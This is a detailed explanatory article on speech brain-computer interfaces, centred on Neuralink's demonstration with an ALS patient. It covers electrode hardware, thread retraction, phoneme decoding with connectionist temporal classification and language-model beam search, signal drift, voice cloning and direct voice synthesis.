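To move a cursor, software has to decode a direction, a speed and perhaps a click. English has about 40 phonemes, each of which combines positions of the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, and a fluent speaker produces ten or more a second. In a tenth of a second, a single nerve cell may fire only a few times or not at all. Waiting for more spikes from the same cell would take too long, because the speaker would already be on the next sound, so a decoder has to combine signals from many cells at once.

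Suppose that each channel gave an independent and equally useful reading. The noise in the combined estimate would then shrink with the square root of the number of channels, *N*:

noise ∝ 1/√*N*

Going from 256 channels to 1,024 would halve the noise, and 3,072 would cut it to just under 30 per cent of the 256-channel level. The real gain is smaller because channels are neither independent nor equally useful. In Neuralink's rats, many spikes appeared on several neighbouring electrodes, though those electrodes were closer together than the N1's.

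The electrodes also have to be in the right place. Neuralink put Arbaugh's threads in the "hand knob", the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. The speech motor cortex is lower on the same ridge, towards the side of the head. Casey Harrell's electrodes are on the left side of the brain, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). His four arrays, each three millimetres square, cover 36 square millimetres, which is smaller than most fingernails. Cells that help control different parts of the mouth lie close together in the speech motor cortex, so closely spaced electrodes can separate patterns that widely spaced ones would blur.

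Some evidence from patients suggests that more electrodes help. Harrell has 256, twice as many as the woman with ALS in the earlier BrainGate speech study, and his system makes far fewer errors. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* gives the extra electrodes as one possible reason. But his system also has better software, and he may have had clearer signals, so this comparison can't show how much the electrodes contributed.

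Comparing electrode counts also overstates the N1's advantage over Harrell's implant. Each of Harrell's 256 electrodes is at the tip of its own needle, so they sample 256 points across the cortex. The original N1 has four times as many electrodes, but they are stacked at different depths and enter the cortex at only 64 points, or 128 in the reported newer version. The stacked electrodes reach cells that a needle tip misses, but if cells in the same column of cortex do similar things, 1,024 electrodes won't give four times as much information about speech as 256.

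Unlike rigid arrays, separate threads let a robot place each one individually, possibly even in the walls of the brain's folds. *The Reconnecting the Hand and Arm with Brain (ReHAB) Commentary*, which outside researchers wrote in response to Neuralink's 2019 paper, called this "perhaps even more attractive" than the higher channel count. Reaching into the folds could matter for speech, because much of the primary motor cortex is hidden inside one.

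### Utah arrays, surface grids and Connexus

Most academic results on speech come from Utah arrays, which are small beds of stiff silicon needles. Other teams lay grids of electrodes on the surface of the brain. Paradromics has put its fully implanted device, Connexus, in one volunteer.

| | What it records | How it goes in | Wires through the skin | Record in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array | Single cells or small groups, at one depth | A surgeon positions it and an air-powered hammer drives it in | Yes | Up to six years, sometimes much less |
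| Surface grid | Combined activity of thousands of cells | A surgeon lays it on the brain | Depends on the system | More than seven years in one woman |
| N1 | Single cells or small groups, at several depths | A robot inserts each thread | No | Since January 2024 |
| Connexus | Individual cells | A surgeon implants it in the cortex | No | Since June 2026 |

The Utah array is the simplest of the three that penetrate the brain. It contains no electronics, so it sends the full signal out along its cables and large computers do all the processing. This design requires two sockets in Harrell's head, which need regular care because they can become infected. When Scientific American described his system in 2024, cables ran from the sockets to four computers on carts. The needles can also cause scar tissue to grow, which separates the electrodes from the cells they record. The speed of scarring varies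 a lot. Harrell used his implant almost every day for nearly two years, for more than 3,800 hours, according to Nature Asia, so rigid needles can last long enough to be very useful.

Surface grids avoid piercing the brain and seem to last longer, but they record the combined activity of many neurons rather than individual spikes. Edward Chang's team in San Francisco has nevertheless used one to decode speech in a woman severely paralysed by a stroke. Decoding speech therefore does not require individual spikes, although most researchers expect them to help.

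The N1 gets rid of the cables and sockets, which makes it far easier to live with and removes a route for infection. But its battery needs charging, it can give off only limited heat, and its radio can send only a summary of what the electrodes record. Implanting it also requires a robot that weighs about a ton.

Connexus, made by Paradromics, is the closest rival. It too records from individual cells and sends its data wirelessly through intact skin, according to Paradromics (2026). The company announced on 14 September, two days before Neuralink's short clip, that its first volunteer had used the device to speak. It reports useful signals on hundreds of channels. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* says that researchers will follow the volunteer for six years, but she has had the implant only since June, so nobody knows yet how long it will last. Paradromics argues that flexible polymer threads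 like Neuralink's tend to fail over the years as moisture gets in, layers peel apart or the threads break. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry about moisture is reasonable. Seo himself called sealing the electronics against the brain's salty fluid a very big challenge for the next implants.

### Thread retraction and how long signals last

Neuralink's best-known hardware problem arose in the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery in January 2024, when some of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) disclosed this in May but said only that "a number of threads" had retracted. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reported the share as 85%.

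According to Seo, Arbaugh was probably the first to notice, because his cursor control got worse. His score on Neuralink's cursor test fell from a peak of about eight bits per second to about two. The engineers then saw changes in the electrodes' electrical resistance and fewer spikes, and the pattern along each thread suggested the threads were moving outwards. Seo said the human brain had moved more during surgery than the team expected from its work on animals.

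Neuralink recovered the lost performance with software. Displaced electrodes were too far from the cells to detect clear spikes, but some could still pick up the general level of activity nearby. The engineers changed the implant's algorithm so that it also sent the strength of the signal in the frequency range of spikes. They retrained the decoder on this data, and Arbaugh's scores rose above their earlier peak.

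For the second participant, Alex, the surgical team reduced the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on his case reported no retraction. This was encouraging, but Alex had received his implant only the month before, and Neuralink had noticed Arbaugh's problem about four weeks after surgery.

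Even without retraction, only about 400 of Alex's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. That is close to what Neuralink had come to expect. In its rats, an average of about 46 per cent of channels recorded spikes. Many electrodes have no active cell near enough to record. At these rates, perhaps 1,200 to 1,400 of Terry's 3,000 channels record spikes, if all of them are electrodes.

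For later participants, Neuralink has mostly published figures on use and performance. The Debrief's *Neuralink's first human trials mark one year of control through telepathy* reported that the first three participants were using their implants for an average of 6.5 hours a day about a year after the first surgery. Another participant, Nick, scored more than ten bits per second within his first week, according to Tesla North. These results make another failure on the scale of Arbaugh's less likely, but they are weak evidence of how many electrodes keep working, since Arbaugh set records with perhaps 15 per cent of his. Live in the Future, a weak source, says that Neuralink had published no detailed data on complications for participants 3 to 21.

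Good software could make up for most of the lost electrodes because controlling a cursor takes so little information. Decoding speech takes more, so a speech decoder that lost 85 per cent of its channels would probably get many more words wrong, though an implant that started with 3,000 channels would have more to spare.

The evidence on longer-term wear comes mainly from animals and the laboratory. Seo described brain tissue from an animal that had carried threads for seven months, with healthy cells touching them and no detectable scarring around them. Neuralink also keeps implants in hot salt water, where they age about four times as fast as they would in the body. By 2024, some had survived two and a half years, the equivalent of a decade. This tests the seals and the case well, but it doesn't reproduce the brain's movement or the immune system's attack on foreign objects.

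Seo believes that scar tissue now holds Arbaugh's remaining threads in place. But scarring also makes threads harder to pull out, so Neuralink removes an older implant by cutting the threads and leaving them in the brain. The company hopes to reduce scarring by inserting threads through the dura instead of opening it, and Musk planned to adopt this method in 2026, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*.

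Zarhin is right that the real test of Terry's implant will take years, but Terry's ALS may make the implant unusable before the electrodes fail. The woman whose surface grid worked for more than seven years also had ALS. She relied on the grid completely for the last four of those years, and lost control of it when the disease destroyed too much of her brain tissue.

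## How brain signals are turned into words

Neuralink has not published a full paper on its speech decoder, but university teams have published papers on theirs, along with recordings that anyone can use to test a new decoder. The standard method comes from the Stanford group that worked with T12, and a group at the University of California, Davis, adapted it for Casey Harrell. A neural network first turns the recordings into probabilities for each speech sound. A search program then looks for the sentence that best fits those sounds, with help from a language model, software that estimates how likely a sequence of words is.

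### From spikes to speech sounds

The software first converts spikes into numbers at regular intervals. In the recordings from T12 and Harrell, it counts the spikes at each electrode in every 20-millisecond interval and measures the strength of the signal in the frequency range of spikes. Harrell's 256 electrodes therefore give 512 numbers, 50 times a second. The software rescales each number against its own recent average and spread, so that a very active electrode doesn't outweigh a quiet one.

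Harrell's system feeds these numbers to a recurrent neural network, a type of network that keeps a running summary of earlier input. Every 80 milliseconds the network takes in the latest 280 milliseconds of data and outputs 41 probabilities. Thirty-nine are for English phonemes, one is for silence or the gap between words, and one is for a "blank" symbol. The output might be 60 per cent for V, 25 per cent for the "th" in "this", and a little for everything else. The software keeps all 41 probabilities because the second most likely sound may be the right one.

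Harrell's decoder tended to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, as expected of a system that picks up movement commands. The movement for a sound also depends on the sound before it. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (Willett, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to improve on Stanford's decoder using T12's recordings. The winning team's network estimated the probabilities of about 1,600 transitions between pairs of sounds, then added up the probabilities of all the transitions ending in the same sound. This cut the share of wrong phonemes from 16.6 to 15.3 per cent. The gain is modest, but it fits the idea that these cells encode movements more than isolated sounds.

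### Lining up the sounds with time

To train the network, engineers need brain recordings for which they know what sentence the person was trying to say. They don't know when each sound in the sentence began, because a person who can't speak clearly doesn't produce clear audio in which to mark the sounds.

Most speech BCIs use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method also used in automatic speech recognition, to turn the network's output at each time step into a sequence of sounds. At every step, the network assigns a probability to each symbol, including a blank that means "no new sound here". A path, which has one symbol per time step, is reduced to a sequence of sounds by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. For example, if AY is the sound of "I" and a dash is the blank, the paths "AY AY – L" and "AY – L L" both reduce to AY L. A blank between two identical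 sounds prevents them from being merged, as with the two N sounds in "unnamed".

The probability of a sequence of sounds is the sum over all the paths that reduce to it:

P(sounds | signals) = Σ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the network assigned to the path's first symbol at the first time step, and so on up to the last step, *t*.

Over three time steps, six paths reduce to a single AY. If AY has a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3 at each step, the path with AY at all three steps has a probability of 0.216. Two paths have two AYs in a row and a blank, at 0.108 each, and three paths have one AY and two blanks, at 0.054 each. The total is 0.594, much higher than any single path's probability. Training adjusts the network to raise this total for the correct sounds, so nobody has to mark when the sounds occurred, and the speaker can pause or drag out a word.

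### Choosing the sentence

Call the recorded signals *X* and a possible sequence of words *W*. The decoder should choose the *W* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first term is the probability of getting these signals if the person was trying to say *W*. The second is the probability that someone would say *W* at all, before anyone looks at the brain data. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of the words given the signals:

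P(*W* | *X*) = P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*X*)

P(*X*) is the same for every candidate sentence, so it makes no difference to the choice.

Real decoders only approximate this rule. In place of the first term, the probability of the signals given the sounds, engineers use the network's estimate of the reverse, the probability of the sounds given the signals. Strictly, they should also correct for how common each sound is, since the network has already learned that from its training sentences. The university decoders make one rough correction of this kind when they divide the probability of the blank, by 7 for T12 and by 90 for Harrell.

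Two kinds of language model are used to estimate the second term. An n-gram model estimates the next word from the few words before it (four, in a 5-gram model), using counts from a large body of text. It is fast but can't use anything further back. A large language model (LLM) uses the whole sentence so far but needs much more computation.

The software adds logarithms instead of multiplying tiny probabilities, and it gives each term a weight:

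score(*W*) = α × log P(sounds of *W* | *X*) + λ × log P(*W*) + bonuses

The bonuses are small additions to a sentence's score for each sound and word. Without them, the search would favour short sentences, because every extra word lowers a sentence's probability.

*LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights for a recent decoder. For the brain signals, α is 0.6 with T12's recordings and 0.4 with Harrell's. For the LLM, λ is 1.2 with both. The low α is better explained by overlap in the brain data than by engineers trusting the language model two or three times as much as the brain. Harrell's network takes in 280 milliseconds of data every 80 milliseconds, so neighbouring outputs are based largely on the same spikes, and adding them up at full weight would count the same evidence several times. Engineers choose the weights by trying different values and keeping those that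 give the fewest wrong words on practice sentences.

The decoder uses a beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial sentences, because there are too many possible sentences to score them all. A vocabulary of 125,000 words allows about two million billion three-word sequences. Feghhi and colleagues' version keeps about a thousand partial sentences. At each time step, it extends each one with every possible symbol, then discards any whose sounds no longer match the beginning of a dictionary word and any whose score is too far below the best.

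A decoder sometimes needs later words to choose between words that sound the same. "There" is more common than "They're", so a decoder that immediately settled on the likelier word could never produce "They're happy". Feghhi and colleagues' decoder avoids this by keeping up to three spellings of each sequence of sounds. An LLM rescores the candidates about once a second during the search, so the words on the screen can change while the person is still speaking. In the older Stanford design, an LLM rescored only the best 100 finished sentences.

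### "I love you" as a worked example

"I love you" has six phonemes: AY for "I", then L, AH and V for "love", then Y and UW for "you". Suppose the network has aligned them in time and produced the probabilities below. The probabilities are illustrative, but the weights are those Feghhi and colleagues used with Harrell's recordings.

| Intended sound | Probability | Nearest rival | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
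| AY | 0.80 | AH | 0.10 |
| L | 0.70 | W | 0.15 |
| AH | 0.40 | OW, as in "low" | 0.35 |
| V | 0.35 | DH, as in "this" | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.45 | L | 0.40 |
| UW | 0.80 | OW | 0.10 |

Choosing the most likely sound in each position gives "I luthe you", which isn't English, so the search compares real sentences. For each one, it multiplies the probabilities of the six sounds, then factors in the language model's score. The scores are natural logarithms, so the search chooses the sentence whose score is closest to zero. The bonuses are the same for all four sentences because each has three words and six sounds.

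| Sentence | Fit to the signals | P(*W*) | Score, equal weights | Score, α = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 0.028 | 1 in 10,000 | −12.8 | −12.5 |
| I loathe you | 0.032 | 1 in 10 million | −19.6 | −20.7 |
| I love Lou | 0.025 | 1 in 10 million | −19.8 | −20.8 |
| I love ewe | 0.028 | 1 in a billion | −24.3 | −26.3 |

The signals alone slightly favour "I loathe you" over "I love you". The language model reverses that order because people say "I love you" far more often. Only the language model rules out "I love ewe", because it sounds exactly like "I love you".

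The same help can put words in a speaker's mouth. Suppose that he has a dog called Lou and really does want to say "I love Lou". This time his signals are clear, and the network gives L a probability of 99 per cent and Y only 0.1 per cent. The signals now favour "Lou" by 990 to 1, but the language model favours "you" by 1,000 to 1. With equal weights "I love you" would just win. With weights of 0.4 and 1.2 it wins easily, because the signals have to overcome the language model's preference raised to the power λ/α:

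1,000^(1.2/0.4) = 1,000³ = 1 billion to one.

So the computer outputs "I love you" to whoever is in the room. The same problem would have worse consequences if a man meant "I loathe you."

Engineers accept this risk because the weights reduce errors across many ordinary sentences, where the common phrase is usually right. The remaining errors are more common in names, jokes, technical terms and other things people rarely say. More context would help, since a language model that had just processed a question about the dog would give "Lou" a much higher probability. A word outside the vocabulary has a probability of zero, however clear the signals, so Harrell's team added the names of his family and the researchers. Harrell can also spell words out letter by letter.

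Some newer systems run several decoders on the same recording and use an LLM to combine the results into one final sentence, which may be one that no decoder proposed. This approach produced the largest gains in the 2024 competition. But according to Willett and colleagues, the third-placed team found that most of its errors came from unwanted introductions and invented text in the LLM's output. Prompting the LLM to choose the most accurate transcript helped, and further training removed these errors.

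A fluent but wrong sentence is more dangerous than a garbled one because the listener has no reason to doubt it. To catch such errors, Harrell sees each sentence on a screen and can mark it as correct, mostly correct or incorrect. If he marks it mostly correct, the system offers up to five alternatives. He also decides whether the computer reads the sentence aloud.

If Terry's decoder works in a similar way, the language model probably contributed a lot to "I love you". A stranger sentence of the same length would have been better evidence of the quality of his signals. The stumble in Quintet's transcript, "I, I love you", is slightly more informative than the phrase itself. A language model would normally give the version without the repeated "I" a higher probability, so the extra word probably came from the signals, either because Terry started twice or because the network detected a sound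 that wasn't there. This is weak evidence, though, because repetitions are common in transcripts of real conversation, and a language model trained on such transcripts would barely lower the probability of a repeated word.

### What is known about Neuralink's decoder

In outline, Neuralink's software for Kenneth Shock decodes phonemes and combines them into words, according to ForkLog, which quotes the company's March statement. ForkLog and TweakTown both say the system turns brain activity into text and then text into voice. TweakTown adds that the process took a few seconds and that Neuralink was aiming for real time. The 125,000-word vocabulary Neuralink announced in October is the same size as the one in the Stanford and Davis decoders, which comes from a public pronouncing dictionary. Neuralink probably uses the same dictionary and a similar search.

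Neuralink has not said what kind of network it uses, how it lines up sounds with time, or how much weight it gives to a language model. It almost certainly uses a language model, because its figure of 5.8 per cent of words wrong would be very hard to reach without one. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder trained to work without a language model on recordings from a person with ALS. It got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong, and most of its mistakes were about where one word ended and the next began.

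Stanford has licensed intellectual property to Neuralink. The inventors include Willett, Jaimie Henderson and Sergey Stavisky, who all worked on the published speech decoders. The licence may not cover speech decoding, but it makes Neuralink less likely to be using a completely different approach.

Neuralink's March descriptions covered Shock's system, and Terry's could be different. If his decoder went straight from brain activity to sound, it would not need the sentence search described above. But he is in the same trial, and the October announcement still mentions text and a word list, so the phoneme method is the best guess for his system too.

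### Training a decoder without clear speech

A new user begins with a copy task, trying to say sentences that appear on a screen. Software converts each sentence into phonemes, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) aligns them with the recording of brain activity. The network doesn't need the person's voice, so the method is the same whether or not they make a sound. Training uses the sentence on the screen as the correct answer, so the network learns from an error if the person misreads the sentence or gives up halfway.

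Harrell's first session suggests that a good implant needs little training data. He tried to say 213 sentences in 30 minutes, all from a 50-word vocabulary, and the system could then decode new sentences from that vocabulary almost perfectly. In the second session he added 260 sentences, and the team switched to the 125,000-word vocabulary. The system can decode words the user hasn't practised because the network learns sounds, which the language model turns into words. Once the network can recognise L, AH and V, the user doesn't have to practise "love", although Harrell's decoder did better on words that had appeared more often in training.

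Researchers had already shown that training a decoder doesn't require an audible voice. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with severe paralysis of the limbs and vocal tract who silently tried to say code words for letters, such as "alpha" for A. A decoder turned these attempts into letters, and a language model helped assemble them into sentences. The system was slow, at about 29 characters a minute, but it worked with a vocabulary of more than a thousand words.

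According to the website Noqta, Neuralink trained Shock's system in stages:

1. Shock spoke sentences aloud while the implant recorded his brain activity.
2. He mouthed words silently.
3. He imagined speaking, without any movement.

Neuralink's March film supports a final stage without movement, but a team member says in it that the aim is attempted speech, not imagined speech. The details of the first two stages are based on Noqta's account.

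Starting with speech aloud makes sense because Shock could still speak, though not clearly, so the engineers could hear when he began and whether he had said the right sentence. Real movement probably also gave them stronger signals. They could then have him stop using his voice, and then stop moving, and retrain the decoder at each stage.

A decoder trained on one kind of speech should partly work on another, because the brain patterns are similar. T12's error rate barely changed when she stopped using her voice. It was 23.8 per cent overall and 24.7 per cent for unvoiced attempts, according to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field. Harrell's decoder, trained on attempts at normal volume, was less accurate when he attempted silent speech, but improved after a session and a half of silent practice. The patterns still differ enough that, in a 2026 study of two people cited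 in the same review, software could tell mouthed, whispered, normal and loud speech apart 94 per cent of the time.

The accounts by Zarhin and Quintet indicate that Terry's training started from attempted speech. Quintet places "hello world" before the team built a decoder, which is slightly puzzling because decoding the phrase would have required one. The most likely explanation is that the team first tested a simple decoder with a few words or phrases and then trained a full one, much as Harrell's team went from 50 words to 125,000.

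If Terry practised "I love you" during training, the network as well as the language model would have had an advantage. Speech BCI tests commonly include sentences that were used in training. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that in one study with a surface grid, the general test sentences had each appeared in the training data about seven times on average. Such practice would make the task easier, but the result would not be fake, since the network still had to distinguish Terry's sentence from others.

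### Signal drift and recalibration

A decoder may become less accurate from one day to the next, even when the person is trying to say the same words, because the recorded signals change. Within a few hours, the brain shifts slightly against the electrodes as the person changes position, and the brain cells' average firing rates rise or fall with tiredness and alertness. The person may also put in less effort as the day goes on. Over days and weeks, an electrode can stop recording one cell and start recording another, and scar tissue can weaken the signal. ALS may also kill some of the cells.

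To the decoder, much of this looks as if someone had turned the volume up on some channels and down on others. A simple model for one channel is:

today's reading ≈ *g* × earlier reading + *b*

where *g* is the change in volume and *b* is a shift in the background level. If the software can estimate *g* and *b*, it can undo them. It can't recover a lost cell, but it can learn to rely more on the others.

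Harrell's system corrects for drift in several ways. It rescales each channel using data from the last 20 sentences. Each day of recording also has its own input layer in the network, which converts that day's numbers into values close to those the rest of the network was trained on. After each sentence for which it has the correct text, the system slightly adjusts the input layer and the main network. About 60 per cent of the data for each update comes from the current day and the rest from earlier days, so that the network doesn't fit one day's data too closely.

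In a copy task, the correct text is the sentence on the screen. At other times, Harrell supplies it by confirming with his eyes that the system got a sentence right. In the first eight months, he used the system purely for his own purposes on 29 days, and he asked for a separate recalibration only three times. Each recalibration took about seven and a half minutes and used 20 sentences.

If the user doesn't confirm anything, the software can treat its own output as correct and learn from that. This saves effort but is risky. In the example above, a system that turned "I love Lou" into "I love you" would learn that the pattern for L means Y and be more likely to repeat the mistake. According to *ALIGN* (2026), such errors can compound when the signals have changed a lot between sessions. *ALIGN* uses adversarial learning, which generally means training a network to produce features from which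 a second network can't identify the session a recording came from. If this works, the features should depend on the words rather than the session.

Correcting for drift doesn't always help much. *NeuroLens* (2026) trained a decoder on 18 days of T12's recordings and tested it on five later days in August 2022, with and without a separate adjustment for each day. The adjustment reduced phoneme errors on four of the five days, but by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points across all five. It helped more when the task was picking the right sentence from a set of candidates. Even with the adjustment, phoneme errors rose from 27 per cent on the first test day to 37 per cent two weeks later. Drift is the most likely cause, though some of the increase may come from harder sentences or a tired speaker.

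Neuralink has said little about how it handles signal drift in speech decoding. It retrained Noland Arbaugh's cursor decoder after his threads moved, so it has experience with a much larger change. IT Home points out that the October announcement gave no data on stability, and a result from a participant's first week would be weak evidence of stability anyway.

If Terry gradually shifted from attempted to inner speech, frequent recalibration could also hide the change. A decoder that updated after every sentence could adapt to it without making more errors.

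### Decoders in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have improved decoders quickly, in part because they can all test on the same recordings from T12 and Harrell. In 2024, Willett and colleagues were surprised that nobody had beaten the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind modern LLMs. They suggested that recurrent networks suit the task because the brain signals for a sound occur close to it in time, and that transformers might need more data. Transformers have since done better. In tests by Feghhi and colleagues, one trained with parts of the recording masked out made clearly fewer errors than the recurrent network on both people's data.

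Feghhi and colleagues' main contribution is a decoder that needs much less memory. The standard search program takes up about 320 gigabytes, far more than a laptop has, mostly because of its huge n-gram model. Theirs needs about 10 because regular checks by the LLM allow it to use a smaller n-gram model. It still runs faster than real time on a powerful graphics card. To run the standard search at home, Terry would need a large machine there or a connection to one elsewhere, which would send his brain data outside the house. A decoder on his own laptop would be more private and would work without an internet connection.

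Other teams want to remove the boundary between the neural network and the language model. In the standard design, engineers train the two separately, and Willett and colleagues often found that reducing phoneme errors did not reduce word errors. An "end-to-end" decoder learns the whole path from brain activity to text at once. *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three components. The first works from the brain activity, the second works from the phoneme probabilities, and the third combines their results with access to the brain activity. The components pass on alternative words as well as their best guesses, so an early mistake can still be corrected.

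Zhang and colleagues report the best results so far for an end-to-end system, which got 3.6 per cent of words wrong on Harrell's public test set. Feghhi and colleagues got 2.1 per cent wrong on the same test with a two-stage system, by having an LLM combine ten versions. But their network processes the whole recording before it gives an answer, so it would not suit a live conversation. All these tests also used old recordings, so the speaker couldn't react to a mistake by slowing down or trying harder.

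*Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) notes that much of the progress on these tests comes from better language modelling rather than better extraction of information from the brain. Users still benefit from more accurate sentences, but a falling error rate does not show that implants are picking up more of what a person is trying to say. The gains should also be smallest for sentences to which a language model assigns a low probability. Some researchers skip text and turn brain activity directly into sound, as a team in California did for a 46-year-old man with ALS, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026).

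## How the words are given the patient's own voice

Neuralink's decoder probably produced "I love you" as text. A voice clone, software that imitates a particular person's voice, then determined how the words sounded, including any tenderness. The clone would have sounded much the same if an engineer had typed them.

### Building the clone

Engineers start with a text-to-speech model already trained on many speakers, so it can pronounce ordinary English. They then fine-tune it (train it a little further) on recordings of one person, which moves its output towards that person's timbre, accent and rhythm. The resulting clone can read out sentences the person never recorded.

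Casey Harrell's team built his voice this way. According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they fine-tuned a model called StyleTTS 2 on recordings from before his illness, including podcasts. Basenor's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again*, a retailer's blog post and so a weak source, says Neuralink used recordings of Kenneth Shock from before his diagnosis in 2020. For Terry, the company would have needed recordings from before those business dinners, because a model trained on slurred speech would reproduce the slur. Some people with ALS "bank" their voice by recording themselves while they can still speak clearly. Paradromics says a speech implant can use a banked voice too.

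Voice cloning doesn't require an implant. Brad Smith, the Neuralink participant who types by moving a cursor, has a voice clone from the company ElevenLabs, according to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*. He used it to narrate a video he had edited with his thoughts. How closely Terry's new voice resembles his old one depends on the recordings and the voice software, so the resemblance isn't evidence of how well the implant works.

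### Where the tone comes from

Text-to-speech software typically converts text into phonemes, predicts how long each should last and how pitch and loudness should change, and then generates the sound. It has to predict these from the wording because ordinary text doesn't specify them. StyleTTS 2 also has a random element, so it can read the same sentence slightly differently each time.

A good voice clone will probably say "I love you" warmly because people usually do. Terry surely meant it warmly, and the sound may have matched his feeling, but it could have been just as warm if he had been bored and testing the loudspeaker.

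Neuralink could in principle also have decoded pitch or loudness and used them to adjust the voice clone, but the available accounts don't suggest that it did. Accounts of Shock's system, including Particle.news' *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient*, describe it as producing text first and then the voice. Quintet writes that Terry's decoder turns his signals into "intended speech in his own natural voice", which fits either design. Neuralink could show which design it used by asking Terry to say one sentence kindly and then angrily, and playing both results.

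The voice clone could have added the extra "I" in "I, I love you", since some recent voice software adds hesitations to sound more natural. A copy of the decoded text would show whether the extra "I" came from the clone or from Terry's brain signals.

### Grok Voice

IT Home reports that the demonstration used Grok Voice, the speech technology for Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI. The other accounts of the clip don't mention this. The claim is still plausible because IT Home seems to have worked from Neuralink's own description, and Neuralink has since connected its implant to Grok in another way. In November, Gubailovsky's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* (2026) described a VOICE participant who silently said "Hey Neuralink" and then a command, which Grok carried out on his computer. The participant also phoned his wife in a synthetic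 voice.

IT Home doesn't explain what Grok Voice did in September. It probably read the decoded text aloud in a voice matched to Terry's old recordings. There is no evidence that Grok composed his message, although it is best known as a chatbot and Futurism reports that Brad Smith uses it to draft replies.

### From starting the system to hearing the words

According to The News International, the man started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it. But the article names the wrong man, so these details need support from another source.

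Neuralink's own material suggests that Terry probably started the system himself in September. According to Gubailovsky, users previously had to press a button to start and end decoding, and the version Neuralink showed in November detects from brain activity when a person wants to speak. "Confirming" may mean only that Terry pressed the button again to end the sentence, or it could mean that he approved the text on a screen, as Harrell does. Quintet's account of the longer film mentions neither. If Terry approved the text, he had read the words before his wife heard them; otherwise, he may have heard them when she did.

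In Harrell's text system, words appear on the screen while he is still trying to speak. The clone reads them out only at the end of the sentence, as *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the main paper on that system, explains. If Terry's system works in the same way, the time in seconds between his starting a sentence and his wife hearing its first word is roughly:

delay ≈ 60*n*/*r* + *c* + *s*

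Here *n* is the number of words, *r* is the speed in words per minute, *c* is the time he takes to end or confirm the sentence, and *s* is the time the software takes to settle on the text and generate the sound. At 75 words a minute, the speed Neuralink announced in October, each word takes 0.8 seconds, so "I love you" takes 2.4 seconds and a 15-word sentence takes 12 seconds, before he confirms the sentence. A faster computer reduces *s*, and automatic detection should reduce *c*, but neither changes the first term, which is usually the largest.

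This estimate fits TweakTown's report that Shock's system took a few seconds. It also means that the October figure of 75 words a minute may overstate how fast the conversation is. IT Home points out that Neuralink did not report text and voice performance separately. If the figure is the speed at which text appears on the screen, a listener who can't see the screen has to wait longer for the words.

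### Turning brain activity directly into sound

Direct voice synthesis avoids the wait by producing sound while the person is still trying to speak, without first turning the words into text. In remarks published by Neurotech Reports, Sergey Stavisky, a senior researcher on the UC Davis work, compared the older text system to text messaging and direct synthesis to a voice call.

Researchers achieved short delays long before they achieved clear speech. In 2009, *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* described a volunteer with locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person aware but almost completely paralysed. He heard a synthesised vowel within 50 milliseconds of the brain activity that controlled it. With practice, he raised his success rate on a three-vowel task from 45 to 70 per cent. In 2021, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive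 recordings* described an experiment in which a 20-year-old woman read 100 words aloud to train the software, then whispered and imagined words while the system played its attempt at each. In 2024, *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* reported intelligible speech that closely resembled the voice of a man with ALS, but it was limited to six words. He could still say those words clearly, so the researchers could match his brain activity to his voice.

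Harrell couldn't provide clear speech to match. Wairagkar, Card and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, used the 256 electrodes he already had. According to *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*, a decoder extracts features of the intended sound, such as pitch and voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate). A vocoder, which is software that builds sound from these features, then produces a voice like his former one. So the timbre is still an imitation, but the timing and part of the melody come from his brain activity.

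A direct decoder is harder to train than a text decoder because it has to produce the right sound at each moment, while a text decoder needs to learn only which sounds occurred and in what order. Maitreyee Wairagkar told UC Davis that the main barrier was not knowing exactly when and how the person was trying to speak. Her team generated artificial speech for the sentences Harrell had tried to say, lined it up in time with his brain activity, and trained the decoder to reproduce the speech.

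Reported delays range from 10 to 25 milliseconds. The shorter figure probably covers only the decoding, while the longer one also includes the playback. Both are too short for a listener to notice. In live use, Harrell turned a sentence into a question, stressed a word of his choice and sang short melodies with three pitches. He could also say "hmm", "eww" and invented words, because the system didn't limit him to words in a dictionary. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* contrasts this with the monotone voices of earlier systems.

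Listeners understood only about 60 per cent of the words, according to Particle.news' *Brain Implant Enables Real-Time Speech for Man With ALS*. A family member who knew the topic would probably have done better, but a stranger who misses two words in five will often lose the meaning of the sentence. Harrell's text system gets far fewer words wrong from the same electrodes, probably because of its language model.

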